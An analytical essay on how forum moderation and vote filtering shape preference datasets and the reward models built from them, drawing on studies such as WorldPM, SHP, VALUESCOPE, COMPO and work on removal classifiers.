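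Suppose a thread has a joke, a sourced answer and a personal anecdote. Of 100 readers, 55 rank them in that order. The other 45 put the sourced answer first, the anecdote second and the joke last. If each reader compares every pair, the wins are:

- sourced answer: 45 against the joke and 100 against the anecdote, 145 in total
- joke: 55 against the sourced answer and 55 against the anecdote, 110 in total
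- anecdote: 45 against the joke and none against the sourced answer, 45 in total

When a dataset compares all pairs equally often, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by total wins, so the sourced answer gets the highest score. If moderators remove the anecdote, only the comparison between the joke and the sourced answer remains. The joke wins that comparison 55 to 45, so it now scores higher. The preference between these two responses is the same in both datasets, as the cancellation argument implies, but their learned ranking is reversed.

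Pukdee and colleagues confirmed in an artificial test that more data doesn't remove this kind of error. They trained models on preferences that no set of Bradley–Terry scores could fit exactly. After 131,072 comparisons, the predicted preferences were still wrong by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 points for preferences that such scores could fit. Training finds the scores that fit best overall, and the comparison distribution determines how much each preference counts.

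### When survival depends on the vote

The cancellation also fails if a pair's chance of surviving depends on which response wins. Let q(A) be the chance that the pair survives if A wins, and q(B) the chance if B wins. The odds of A beating B in the surviving data are the true odds multiplied by q(A)/q(B), and the difference between their learned scores shifts by ln(q(A)/q(B)).

Suppose readers prefer a joke to a sourced answer 60% of the time. A joke at the top of the page attracts more reports, so moderators remove 70% of the jokes that win and only 20% of those that lose. Out of 100 comparisons, 18 of the joke's 60 wins and 32 of its 40 losses remain. The joke now wins only 36% of the time, and its lead in learned reward changes from 0.41 points to a deficit of 0.58. A developer who wants sourced answers would welcome this result, but the remaining comparisons no longer reflect what most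 readers preferred.

On Stack Exchange the bias probably runs in the opposite direction, because a positive score protects an answer from most removals by other users. Suppose a weak kind of answer loses 80 of 100 comparisons, and users remove half of the losing answers and none of the winning ones. That leaves 40 losses and 20 wins, so the win rate for this kind of answer rises from 20% to 33%, which makes it look better than it is.

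SHP's minimum score of 2 may have a similar effect, although the dataset's builders, not the moderators, imposed it. A weak comment that loses often scores below the minimum, so the pair is left out of the dataset. When the same kind of comment wins, both scores are more likely to meet the minimum.

When a dataset draws on archives, removing a comment can change a pair's label as well as its chance of being included. The dataset may take the comment's text from a copy made before removal and its vote score from afterwards. Because the removed comment had less time to collect votes, it may lose to one that readers liked less. This could have affected Anthropic's 2021 data.

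Moderators can also influence the labels by changing who votes. Suppose a forum has equal numbers of two kinds of reader. One kind prefers a joke to a sourced answer 80% of the time and the other 30% of the time, so the joke wins 55% of votes. If strict moderation drives away half of the first group, the joke's share falls to 47%, even though neither group's taste has changed and moderators may never have touched either comment.

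Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call this problem confounding because the people who judge some texts differ systematically from those who judge others. They tested it on a version of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons in which artificial labels judged each response by both standards. In the most extreme condition, the training data had helpfulness labels only for ordinary requests and harmlessness labels only for prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. The reward models were given the standard to apply, but their accuracy was just under 55% on the kind of prompt for which that standard had no training labels. Accuracy improved when the training data included some examples of each standard applied to each kind of prompt.

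Forum data has a similar structure, because voters in a history forum mostly judge history answers that the forum's moderators allowed. There is little direct evidence on whether moderation changes who votes. Zhao and colleagues found no clear link between removal rates and willingness to upvote, but their survey could not include people who had already left.

### Whether pretraining can fill the gap

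One objection to the witty insult example is that no real reward model starts with an insult weight of 0. Developers build reward models from language models already trained on an enormous amount of text, including many insults and people's reactions to them. Such a model might give an insult a low score even if no insult lost a comparison in the preference data.

Christian and colleagues provide evidence that values carry over from pretraining. They had reward models score every word in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had used the same preference data to build one reward model on Google's Gemma and another on Meta's Llama. The Gemma model scored variations of "Love" highest, while the Llama model scored variations of "Freedom" highest. Across ten leading reward models, those built on Llama ranked words about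 individual achievement higher than those built on Gemma did, and those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher.

The researchers then trained their own reward models from both base models on identical data. The difference narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. Largely overcoming it took about 100,000 preference pairs or more, and even then a difference remained between models built on Qwen and the other two.

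Pretraining therefore fills gaps, but how it fills them depends on the base model. Two developers could train on the same moderated forum data and get different scores for the responses that moderators removed. The study used mostly one-word answers and did not test insults, and base models may agree more about insults than they do about love and freedom. On the other hand, 100,000 pairs with some evidence about a value are more likely to correct it than any number of pairs with none.

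A base model's knowledge of insults also depends on whether its training text was filtered. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a small language model, Olmo-1B, on cleaned web text mixed with 0% to 25% text from 4chan, an anonymous forum with few restrictions. Models trained on a larger share of 4chan text were better at detecting toxic language. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity were also about one percentage point more accurate, on average, at separating toxic from harmless text when 4chan made up 25% of the training text than when there was none.

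In a separate experiment with tiny models and artificial data, the same researchers found that when a feature was rare in training, its internal representation overlapped more with those of other features. This makes the crude model of informality more realistic. If a base model has seen few insults, it may represent them much like other informal writing, and a reward model built on it may be unable to score the two differently. A developer who filters both the pretraining text and the preference data cannot count on either to make up for what the other lacks.

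Recognizing an insult is also different from predicting how people would rank it. Predicting the ranking matters more for many of the comments that moderators remove under local rules. A base model can probably detect whether a history answer cites sources, but pretraining doesn't give it a firm estimate of how much r/AskHistorians readers care about citations.

### Whether harmlessness data can fill the gap

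Developers can add separate data about harm, as Stanford advises. Anthropic's human comparisons, for example, include 42,000 pairs about harmlessness, according to *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024).

*RewardBench* (2024), a set of tests for reward models, shows how much difference such data can make. Its safety tests mostly check whether a reward model scores a refusal higher than a harmful answer when the request is dangerous or offensive. SteamSHP-XL, a reward model that Stanford trained on SHP and Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, got 85.5% on ordinary chat but 29.0% on safety, where guessing would get 50%. It scored the refusal higher in just 3% of the pairs about dangerous requests.

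SteamSHP-XL's low safety score may be due to what its training preferences measured, rather than to SHP's moderators removing toxic comments. The same tests included two models trained on the BeaverTails dataset. According to *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023), the dataset's developers collected separate judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness for the same responses and trained one model on each. No forum moderators had filtered those responses, and many of the prompts were deliberate attempts to provoke harmful answers. The helpfulness model still scored 29.4% on safety, almost exactly the same as SteamSHP-XL, while the harmlessness model scored 81.8%.

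Labels that favor helpfulness are therefore enough to produce a very low safety score, even when the data includes harmful responses. If moderators had left every toxic comment in SHP's subreddits, a reward model trained on the votes might still have preferred a helpful answer to a refusal. RewardBench can't isolate the effect of moderation, and it tests refusals, whereas forum moderators mostly deal with insults, spam and broken rules.

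The harmlessness model's results also show the problem with relying on such data alone. For the harmless requests that sounded dangerous, it gave the better response the higher score only 35.2% of the time, which means it usually gave the higher score to an unnecessary refusal. On ordinary chat, its accuracy was 61.7%, compared with 81.8% for the helpfulness model. Developers have to combine the two kinds of judgment and decide how to balance them, because neither dataset determines the right balance.

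The reply largely succeeds for toxic content. Filling a known gap can also take little data. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) found that leading reward models give high scores to some poor responses unlike their training data, and that adding about 1,000 pairs in which such responses lose makes a model more robust. But harmlessness data contains no comparisons for an unsourced history answer or a reply in r/changemyview that agrees with the poster. A developer could write pairs for these cases too, but would first have to find out which kinds of answers the moderators and their bots had removed.

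## What datasets and models built on forum votes favour

Moderation could make some kinds of response scarce in the pairs left in forum data, and could lead communities with different rules to reward different things. Voting habits, topics and membership can produce the same patterns, so a study helps identify the effects of moderation only to the extent that its method separates them from the effects of these other factors.

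### What Reddit's votes reward

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, analyzed seven preference datasets without deciding in advance what to look for. They distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from the preferences people express in it. A dataset can measure a preference only if the two responses in its pairs differ in the relevant way. If the responses in every pair are both secular or both traditional, the labels can't show which outlook people prefer. Expressed preferences are the differences that predict which response people chose. On a forum, commenters and moderators determine which preferences the pairs can measure, and the preferences expressed come from the votes.

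The method starts with an embedding model, which turns each response into 1,536 numbers representing its meaning. The researchers subtract one response's numbers from the other's to represent how the two differ. People can't interpret the result directly, so the researchers train a sparse autoencoder on it. This small neural network summarizes each pair's 1,536 differences in 32 numbers, called features, and uses them to reconstruct the full list of differences. It is "sparse" because only about four of the 32 features may be nonzero for a typical pair. Because of this limit, the network does best if each feature stands for a difference that recurs in many pairs, such as one response being a joke. A positive value means the first response has more of that quality, a negative value means the second has more, and zero means the feature doesn't distinguish them.

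Next, a language model reads five pairs with large values for a feature and describes what they have in common. A second language model checks the description on 300 other pairs by deciding which response in each pair fits it better. The researchers keep the description only if these decisions match the feature's values more closely than chance would explain. For Reddit, the descriptions of 25 of the 32 features passed.

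Finally, a regression estimates how each feature relates to people's choices when the two responses are equally long. The result is a change in win rate, which is the difference between how often a response wins when it has more of the feature than the other response and how often it wins when it has less.

The Reddit data came from SHP-2. The researchers kept pairs in which the preferred comment had at least 10 upvotes and at least twice as many as the other, took no more than 1,000 pairs from any subreddit, and left out questions with an objectively correct answer. (SHP-2 also contains Stack Exchange pairs, and the list of filters doesn't mention dropping them.) These are some of the features they found:

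| What the response does | Change in win rate (percentage points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gives concise, direct advice | +31 | 19% |
| Gives a long explanation or personal anecdote | +29 | 20% |
| Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of concrete guidance | +10 | 18% |
| Uses informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |
| Leaves out measurements, exact data and links | +7 | 10% |
| Makes a joke instead of giving detailed guidance | +3 | 11% |
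| Gives a detailed answer with explanations | −10 | 30% |
| Gives a brief reply without substance | −12 | 8% |

Some of these rows seem to contradict each other. Long explanations gain 29 points, while detailed answers with explanations lose 10. Movva and colleagues warn that a short description rarely captures everything a feature responds to, and recommend reading the underlying pairs before drawing conclusions.

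The effect of jokes is also small. Only 12 of the 25 features had a statistically significant relationship with people's choices, and 15 had larger effects than the joke feature, so its three-point effect may be due to chance. A second test provides better evidence. A language model judged 10,000 random pairs from each dataset for the same qualities, which made the datasets comparable. Flippant jokes raised the win rate on Reddit and Arena and lowered it in Anthropic's human comparisons. An informal tone raised the win rate on Reddit but reduced it more than any other quality in PRISM, a dataset in which annotators discussed contentious subjects with 21 language models.

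These results reflect how people voted more than what moderators removed. By the cancellation argument in the previous section, removing most of a forum's jokes wouldn't by itself change how often the remaining jokes win. The joke feature appears in about one pair in nine, so moderators evidently left many jokes to vote on.

Removing comments is more likely to affect which features the data can measure. None of the 25 Reddit features concerns insults, profanity or harmful requests. In Anthropic's comparisons, one feature is a neutral tone without profanity, which distinguishes the responses in 11% of pairs. Several others concern violent or unethical requests. Moderation could explain the difference, but so could the prompts, since people asking Reddit for advice seldom try to provoke a harmful answer. The minimum of 10 upvotes may also have excluded some insults. Even the rarest Reddit feature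 appears in 7% of pairs, so a kind of comment that was uncommon before moderation might never have had its own feature.

The features also leave out part of what a reward model learns. On Reddit, the features had an AUC of 0.717, compared with 0.833 for a reward model trained on the full text. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction, so the features account for about 65% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. Moderation might have affected the remainder in ways that nobody has described.

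Arena shows what people may choose when no moderator screens the responses first. A refusal lowered a response's win rate there by 31 points, and the other response was often unsafe. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a reward model on the corrected data. Its accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2, a newer version of RewardBench, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, and its other scores hardly changed. Guessing would get 25% on the safety part. They could do this because Arena's pairs included both the refusals and the unsafe answers. A developer using forum data has no label to reverse if moderators removed one of the two comments before anyone could compare them.

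### Stack Exchange, Reddit and Quora compared

If strict moderation improves preference data, a strictly moderated site should produce better reward models. In *WorldPM*, Wang and colleagues collected 800,000 pairs each from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Quora, another question-and-answer site. They trained the same language model, with 7 billion parameters, on each set. The table shows how often each resulting reward model scored the better response higher on five sets of tests:

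| Training data | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | PPE, human choices | PPE, objective answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 84.4% | 72.5% | 76.7% | 62.8% | 62.1% |
| Reddit | 77.0% | 60.7% | 59.5% | 55.1% | 59.4% |
| Quora | 69.0% | 60.9% | 66.1% | 60.2% | 57.7% |

Stack Exchange comes first on every test, as the quality-control view would predict. Reddit leads Quora by 8 points on RewardBench but trails it by almost 7 on RMB, a set of tests that GPT-4 labeled and people checked. How strictly the forums are moderated can't alone explain both results.

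The researchers also noticed that Stack Exchange has few extremely short replies, and they suspect that moderators remove replies without much substance. They had no record of removals to check this against, and people who answer technical questions may simply write few one-line replies.

Stack Exchange's lead probably comes less from the subjects of its questions than from something its sites share. A model trained only on its mathematics site and another trained only on Stack Overflow each scored 83.3% on RewardBench, and one trained on the remaining sites scored 85.7%. Pairs about mathematics alone worked nearly as well as the full mixture.

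However, Stack Exchange's sites have much more in common than strict moderation. They attract people who want to solve specific problems, and WorldPM counts the asker's acceptance of an answer as an extra upvote. Moderators also leave many wrong answers up, and some of the data's value may come from those answers.

How the researchers built the pairs may also have put Reddit at a disadvantage. They picked two random replies with different vote scores and had no timing rule like SHP's, so some of the Reddit labels probably reflect early posting. Early answers have an advantage on the other sites too, but the comparison doesn't show which site this affects most.

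Another WorldPM experiment suggests that Quora's problem lies in its labels. The researchers scored every pair with an existing 72-billion-parameter reward model and dropped those where its ranking differed from the voters'. Training on the filtered pairs instead of the full set raised the RewardBench score from 69.0% to 85.4% for Quora, but only from 84.4% to 84.9% for Stack Exchange. Wang and colleagues first interpret this as more evidence of Stack Exchange's stricter quality control.

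A moderator usually removes a comment because of what it contains, but the filter drops a pair because of which comment won, so it directly changes the preferences in the data. Models trained only on the discarded Stack Exchange pairs scored 16% to 20% on RewardBench, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The discarded pairs were therefore not random errors, since the models had learned a consistent preference for responses that the test counts as worse. The researchers conclude that filtering makes a new model reproduce the older model's preferences, and they argue against treating forum votes as noise. Much of Quora's improvement may therefore have come from the reward model that did the filtering.

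The main experiment trained models of up to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million preference pairs from Stack Exchange. With more data, the models got steadily better at spotting answers with deliberate flaws, such as an inserted factual error. Larger models also improved on questions with a correct answer. More data brought no clear improvement on tests of people's or GPT-4's subjective preferences.

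Style seems to be part of the reason. Early in training, the model was right on 82% of the pairs where voters preferred the longer answer, but only 57% of those where they preferred the shorter one. It later improved on the second group without getting worse on the first, and its choices depended less on length. When the researchers used it to choose among many responses to the same prompt, its picks became shorter as training continued. Many subjective tests reward length, so a model that has learned to rely on it less can score worse on them.

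A reward model trained on votes from a moderated forum can evidently learn to prefer refusals of harmful requests without seeing many harmful answers, perhaps because its base model can already recognise such requests. The 7- and 72-billion-parameter WorldPM models, trained only on Stack Exchange votes, scored above 90% on RewardBench's safety tests. Stanford's SteamSHP-XL scored only 29.0%, but the two projects used different base models and data, so the gap has no single explanation. With more training, the WorldPM models also became too cautious about harmless requests that sound dangerous.

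Forum votes also helped in the training of Qwen, Alibaba's family of language models. The team trained two reward models on its own preference data, after first training one of them on the Stack Exchange pairs. It then used each reward model to train a 32-billion-parameter model. On the team's internal tests, the version with forum training scored higher in coding (64.5 against 56.6), instruction following (66.2 against 61.2) and creative writing (78.1 against 73.5). It also scored 2.3 points higher in mathematics and 1.1 points higher in open-ended questions. These results show that a strictly moderated site's votes are useful to a current developer, but not what the strict moderation contributed, because the other reward model had no forum training.

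### What varies from one subreddit to another

Subreddits use the same software and voting buttons, so comparing them avoids some of the differences between sites. In *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values*, Goyal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) studied 16,000 highly upvoted comments from 80 large subreddits, 100 from each subreddit in 2016 and 100 in 2022. They first excluded comments that had been removed. GPT-4o read each comment together with the one it replied to and listed up to three keywords for why people might have upvoted it. The researchers then grouped the keywords into 64 values for 2016 and 72 for 2022. When two people checked a sample of 160 comments, 77% of the values fit.

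Humor appeared among the upvoted comments of all 80 subreddits in 2016 and of every subreddit except r/legaladvice in 2022, and GPT-4o found it in 42% of all the comments. In most subreddits, however, comments that scored higher on a combined measure of politeness, agreement and support were less likely to be highly upvoted. If this holds for question-and-answer forums, the civility of answers in a preference dataset is due more to the people who write them, or to moderators, than to voters.

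The study comes closest to showing an effect of moderation when it compares the values voters reward with subreddit rules. Both r/legaladvice and r/science restrict personal anecdotes, and the researchers did not find "personal" among the rewarded values in either subreddit. They also did not find "guidance" in r/depression or r/Showerthoughts, whose rules discourage advice. Goyal and colleagues suggest that rules affect which values appear, but they make no claim about cause.

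These examples are weak evidence that rules had an influence. In the 2022 sample, "personal" appeared in more than 20 but fewer than 60 of the 80 subreddits, so at least 21 lacked it. If rules had no influence, the chance that two particular subreddits both lacked it would be at least (21/80) × (20/79), or about 7%, and could be as high as 54%. "Guidance" appeared in at most 20 subreddits, so the same chance for that word would be at least 56%. The researchers also chose these examples after seeing the results. Even if the connection with the rules is real, it could have arisen because readers of r/science dislike anecdotes and downvote them.

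GPT-4o labelled 135 of the comments, fewer than 1% of the total, as unworthy of upvotes. The researchers sorted these by the model's explanations and found 58 with offensive or derogatory language and 25 with personal attacks. Moderators had left these comments up and readers had voted them near the top of their subreddits, so voting doesn't reliably filter out what moderators miss.

In *VALUESCOPE*, Park, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to separate a comment's style from its content. For each of 13 subreddits about gender, politics, science and finance, they trained a model to predict a comment's vote score. On average, the models correctly picked the higher-scoring of two comments 73.9% of the time. They did best when they also had the post's title and the time of the comment, so some of this accuracy comes from knowing when people posted.

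The researchers then had a language model rewrite comments in five versions that differed in a single quality. The versions might range from very toxic to very supportive while making the same point, or change "ty!" to "thank you" to test formality. After discarding a third of the rewrites for poor quality, they used each subreddit's model to predict how many votes the rest would get. In r/askscience, where people ask scientists questions, the model predicted the most votes for supportive, serious comments. In r/shittyaskscience, a parody of that forum, supportiveness had less effect on the prediction. In the political subreddits, predicted votes dropped as comments became more casual.

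These preferences match the subreddits' rules, and r/askscience doesn't allow jokes or memes. But that rule also makes the prediction less reliable, because the r/askscience model was trained on few jokes that readers could vote on. To score a rewritten comment that jokes, the model has to extrapolate from serious comments and from the general Reddit data used in its initial training. It might score jokes low because readers would dislike them, or only because jokes are rare in r/askscience. Rewriting the comments controls for content, but it can't supply votes on the kinds of comment that moderators removed. The researchers leave the role of moderators to future work.

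*VALUESCOPE* also provides some evidence about whether membership explains the differences between subreddits, because many people write in more than one. Users of r/wallstreetbets, a forum known for profanity and risky trades, wrote more politely and formally when they posted in r/stocks, so the difference between these two forums can't be due only to who belongs to them. People may adapt to the rules, to how others write, or to the reaction they expect from voters.

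A split in r/wallstreetbets shows how hard these influences are to separate. In 2021, some members founded r/wallstreetbetsnew, and one complained that the original forum's moderators were steering discussion away from certain stocks. After the split, predicted votes in the new forum favoured supportive comments more and humour less, while the reverse happened in the old one. If that complaint was typical of the members who left, moderation changed which comments were rewarded in the original forum by changing who remained there to vote.

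Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024), in *COMPO*, tested how much it helps a reward model to know which community it is judging for. They collected about 1.4 million pairs from 187 subreddits, using SHP's timing rule. They trained one reward model on the questions and comments alone, and another that also received the subreddit's name. Each model then predicted the votes in pairs it hadn't seen:

| Subject | Accuracy without the name | Accuracy with the name |
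|---|---|---|
| Science | 66.1% | 66.2% |
| Finance | 65.7% | 66.0% |
| Politics | 63.4% | 64.2% |
| History | 64.1% | 65.2% |
| Gender and sexuality | 63.3% | 64.5% |

A subreddit's name stands for everything about it, including its moderation, topic and members, but adding it improved accuracy by at most 1.2 points. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the name is often redundant, because a question about string theory, for example, already indicates its forum. The history group includes both r/AskHistorians and r/History, which get similar questions but differ in whether answers must cite sources. Accuracy for this group rose by 1.1 points, which could reflect that difference in standards or could be chance, since the test set had only 591 history questions. The name mattered more when the researchers trained language models to write answers. People preferred answers from models that had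 the right name, and a random name made the results worse.

The accuracy test used only surviving comments from the same subreddits, so a reward model could score just as well even if it badly misjudged the kinds of answer that moderators removed. The small gains in accuracy are therefore weak evidence that moderation is a minor influence.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares a forum's data with and without the comments that its moderators removed. Researchers could do this by training two reward models, one on pairs of surviving comments and one on pairs drawn from everything people posted. Both would need the same base model, number of pairs and training settings. Training each version on several random samples would show how much such models differ by chance.

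The researchers would first have to get the missing text. Early archive copies would supply most of what human moderators removed, but a subreddit's moderators would have to share the comments that AutoModerator had held or removed. The researchers should leave out anything that authors had deleted themselves.

The labels are a bigger problem, because removed comments have no settled vote score. Regular readers of the subreddit could supply new labels by comparing comments without seeing scores, authors' names or which comments moderators had removed. They would have to judge the surviving pairs as well, because if those pairs kept labels from the old votes, any difference between the two reward models might come from the change of judges.

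The choice of subreddit would determine whether the experiment could find anything. If each version used 10,000 pairs, only about 200 pairs in the complete version would include a removed comment at a removal rate of 1%, compared with about 7,000 at a rate of 45%. A heavily filtered question-and-answer forum would give the clearest result, but it wouldn't be typical of SHP's sources. One of SHP's cooking or engineering forums would be more representative, but the researchers would need many more pairs.

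They should then test both models on surviving pairs and, separately, on new pairs that include a removed comment. The models will probably do about equally well on the surviving pairs, so the pairs with removed comments are the important test. If the two models disagree on 15% of these pairs, the researchers would need roughly 3,000 of them to have a good chance of detecting a two-point difference in accuracy. They could also have each model choose among a language model's responses to the same questions, and ask readers to compare the choices. This would show whether the difference matters in developers' actual use of reward models.

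Restoring all the removed comments together would mix several effects, and training further versions that each restore only one kind would help separate them. If restoring spam and abuse makes little difference, developers lose little when moderators remove them. Restoring comments from new accounts should also change little if newcomers write the same kinds of answer as everyone else. Restoring comments that broke a local rule, such as a ban on anecdotes, is the most likely to change the model's scores. These comments are also the most relevant to the objection that moderators put their own values into the data.

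This design measures only the direct effect of missing comments, not how moderation changed who stayed on the forum, what they wrote or how they voted. To study those changes, researchers could find a subreddit that suddenly adopted a new rule and compare how its comments and votes changed with how they changed in similar subreddits that didn't adopt it. A subreddit's membership and topic would change less over a few months than they differ between two forums, though a rule adopted in response to a crisis would be a poor test.

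An easier version of the experiment needs no removed comments. Researchers could apply an artificial rule to SHP-2, for example by using the joke feature to find joking comments and dropping half, nine tenths or all of them. They would replace the lost pairs with others, train a reward model on each version of the dataset, and test it on held-out pairs that include jokes. Every label would be a real vote, and the researchers would know exactly what they had removed. If only the model trained without any jokes was less accurate on those pairs, moderation would matter mainly where a rule is enforced almost completely. The votes would still come from threads in which readers had seen the jokes, so the experiment couldn't show how a real ban would have changed the voting.

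## Using removal decisions as preference labels

A dataset builder who recovers removed comments could also label each one as the rejected response and a surviving comment as the preferred response. This makes sense only if removals depend on what a comment says and the reasons for them still matter outside the subreddit. Researchers have tested both conditions by training models to predict what moderators remove.

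### Removals as verdicts

CreativePreferences, the dataset that Spangher and colleagues built, contains 2.8 million texts from seven fields, including mathematics, law, journalism and humor. Nobody compared these texts for the researchers. The labels come from 317 million judgments that people had already made for their own purposes, and the dataset sorts them into three kinds:

- gatekeeper verdicts, in which someone accepts or rejects each submission, as a conference does with papers
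- expert curation, in which editors or judges pick a few winners from a pool
- community votes, which add up the reactions of many readers

Removals count as gatekeeper verdicts. The comparison with a conference is imperfect, because reviewers read every paper while moderators never look at many comments.

For r/Jokes, Spangher and colleagues gathered 106,937 removed posts and 184,774 kept ones, and used 18,879 of them to test their models. For nine more subreddits, they took removed texts from the 2016–2017 collection described earlier and matched them with equal numbers of kept texts. Five of these subreddits relate to humor, such as r/funny and r/Showerthoughts. The other four are about books and long stories, such as r/books and the horror forum r/nosleep. The researchers call all these texts posts, but the 2016–2017 collection consists of comments. If the kept texts were posts that open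 a thread, a model could partly have learned to tell posts from comments.

They compared three ways of predicting removal. The first used only programs that measure properties such as length. The second added written criteria, which a language model applied to each text. The third, the full model, was a language model trained directly on the texts and the moderators' decisions. The scores are AUCs, so guessing would get 0.5:

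| Removals in | Programs | Programs and written criteria | Full model | Written criteria's share of the full model's gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/Jokes | 0.603 | 0.904 | 0.923 | 96% |
| Five humor subreddits | 0.561 | 0.714 | 0.816 | 68% |
| Four long-form subreddits | 0.551 | 0.606 | 0.889 | 27% |

In r/Jokes, the full model predicted removals better than it predicted votes, for which it scored 0.760. Removals are therefore not arbitrary, which supports the view that builders lose information when they discard them.

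The written criteria's score for r/Jokes is less reliable, and Spangher and colleagues call it unstable. A second calculation gave 0.701, which would cut the share from 96% to 48%. They divided the posts into 55 groups by date, and leaving out one group changed the second score by 0.187. When they compared only posts from the same group, the score was 0.897. The criteria therefore seem to work well within most periods, with one unusual period distorting the overall score.

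The low share for the long-form subreddits has a different explanation. Their moderators evidently weigh the criteria differently, but a model fitted to several subreddits at once has to use one weighting for all of them. Fitting the same criteria to each subreddit separately raised the score from 0.606 to between 0.696 and 0.837. In the humor subreddits, it rose from 0.714 to between 0.727 and 0.802. People can describe much of what r/books removes, but the description doesn't fit r/nosleep. Preference data that combines removals from many subreddits will include these disagreements.

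### Dates and other false clues

In the first version of the nine-subreddit data, the removed texts covered eleven months, but the kept texts from each subreddit covered at most six days. A model could recognize many removed texts by their mentions of events from other months. Spangher and colleagues found the problem by inspecting which words and strings predicted removal. They collected new kept texts spread evenly over the eleven months, deleted moderation notices from both groups and retrained the models. The full model's scores fell by 0.02 to 0.03, so the date explained only a small part of its success.

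Much of the rest may still be superficial. On the corrected data, a simple program that uses only short strings of characters scored 0.760 for the humor subreddits and 0.808 for the long-form ones, better than the written criteria and not far below the full model. A reward model trained on removals could likewise learn a list of suspicious words and little about what makes an answer good.

Moderation can also contaminate vote labels. In their data from r/WritingPrompts, where people post stories, the researchers found that their procedure had labeled 1,957 removal notices as low-scoring stories. A model trained on these labels would have treated removal notices as examples of bad fiction. SHP avoids most of this problem by excluding comments from moderators.

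### Phrases that predict removal

*Decoding the Rule Book* examines which words and phrases are associated with comment removal in 97 subreddits, using the same 2016–2017 collection. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each subreddit on equal numbers of removed and surviving comments. During training, a program cuts a random stretch of words out of each comment, such as "a stupid" from "You asked a stupid question". The classifier scores the stretch and the remainder separately, then adds the two scores and converts the sum into a probability of removal. Because the stretches vary in length, the classifier learns to score a phrase on its own.

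The researchers then collected frequent phrases of one to nine words and scored them with every classifier, producing a table with a row for each phrase and a column for each subreddit. "Trump" scores 1.00 in r/Games and 0.93 in r/history, but only 0.58 in r/politics, where he is on topic. "Russian" scores 0.96 in r/politics and 0.56 on average, because r/politics members used the word to accuse each other of being Russian spies.

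Removal can be predicted largely from short phrases. A standard classifier given whole comments had an average AUC of 0.90, and averaging the scores of every three-word sequence gave 0.83. However, some phrases may score high only because of when they were common. The removed comments date from May 2016 to March 2017, but the surviving ones come from October and November 2016, so a phrase that became common in early 2017 could look like a sign of removal. Spangher and colleagues had to correct a similar mismatch.

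To compare these patterns with the written rules, the researchers asked ChatGPT to judge the same comments. It had an AUC of 0.72 when they gave it the subreddit's name and 0.63 when they gave it the rules. They suggest that ChatGPT already recognizes common violations such as abuse, and that the wording of the more specific rules doesn't show how moderators apply them. Differences between the prompts may also have contributed. In one, the researchers asked whether moderators would remove the comment, and in the other, they asked whether the rules prohibited it. Moderators leave up most violations, so these questions can have different answers.

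The rules did help in some subreddits, though not enough to match a classifier trained on past removals. In r/fantasyfootball, where people manage imaginary teams of real players, they raised ChatGPT's F1 score from 0.32 to 0.48, while the trained classifier scored 0.82. (F1 combines the share of removed comments a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct.) The phrases most typical of removals there included "thinking about starting" and "should I use". They probably come from people asking which players to pick, since the subreddit bans separate threads about a member's own team. The same question may be welcome in another thread, but the data doesn't record which thread a comment came from.

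In r/Games, the names of game companies scored high, and the researchers found that moderators had often removed comments criticizing those companies, although no common rule obviously covers such criticism. Place names such as "Utah" also scored high, apparently because the moderators were strict about staying on topic.

A single classifier trained on 60 subreddits, with no information about where each comment came from, had an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.90 for the separate classifiers. When Kumar and colleagues predicted votes, the subreddit's name made little difference. The two tests use different measures and methods, but the contrast suggests that removals depend more on the community than votes do.

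A builder might also want to use such a classifier to label comments when it isn't known whether moderators removed them. The balanced test makes this look easier than it is. *Decoding the Rule Book* estimates that moderators normally remove about 5% of comments. Suppose a classifier is right about 80% of removed comments and 80% of surviving ones. Out of 100 comments, it would flag 4 of the 5 that moderators remove and 19 of the 95 they leave up, so 19 of its 23 "rejected" labels would be wrong.

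### Transfer to other subreddits

If removals reflected a general standard of quality, a model trained on some subreddits should predict removals in others. Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *MoMoE* with groups of small language models that they call experts. One group had seven experts, each trained on a different subreddit. Two of these subreddits, r/AskHistorians and r/changemyview, are also in SHP. The other group had five, each trained on one kind of violation, such as incivility or off-topic comments. For each new comment, the system chooses the most relevant experts and combines their decisions.

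The best version with subreddit experts had an F1 score of 0.72 on 30 subreddits that no expert had trained on, and the best version with violation experts scored 0.67. The strongest single model trained on all seven subreddits scored 0.656. A widely used toxicity detector scored 0.38, probably because many removals were for reasons other than abuse.

If half the comments in a test are ones that moderators removed, a model that flags every comment has an F1 score of 0.67. The main test was probably balanced like this, since the paper gives separate results for an imbalanced one. If so, the best system was only slightly better than a rule that ignores the text. Some versions with subreddit experts scored as low as 0.45 in r/hillaryclinton and as high as 0.78 in r/Overwatch, a video game forum. Scores for violation experts varied less, from 0.58 to 0.69, which fits the idea that subreddits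 share core norms and add their own rules.

Even within one subreddit, removals can be hard to predict. The better of two models trained on a single subreddit's removals scored 0.918 in r/changemyview and 0.769 in r/AskHistorians, but 0.625 in r/AskReddit. Goyal and colleagues warn that moderators can be inconsistent and that local norms, bias and fatigue may influence their decisions.

### What a removal can mean

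The 2016–2017 collection records which comments moderators removed but not why. A "rejected" label would treat all these removals alike, although they would teach a reward model very different things:

| Reason for removal | What the label would teach a reward model |
|---|---|
| Abuse or spam | To score abuse and spam low, as most developers want |
| Off-topic | To score a subject low, even where it is relevant |
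| Duplicate | To score a good answer low because someone else gave it first |
| Wrong format | To score low whatever breaks one subreddit's format |
| Reply to a removed comment, or new account | Nothing reliable about the text |
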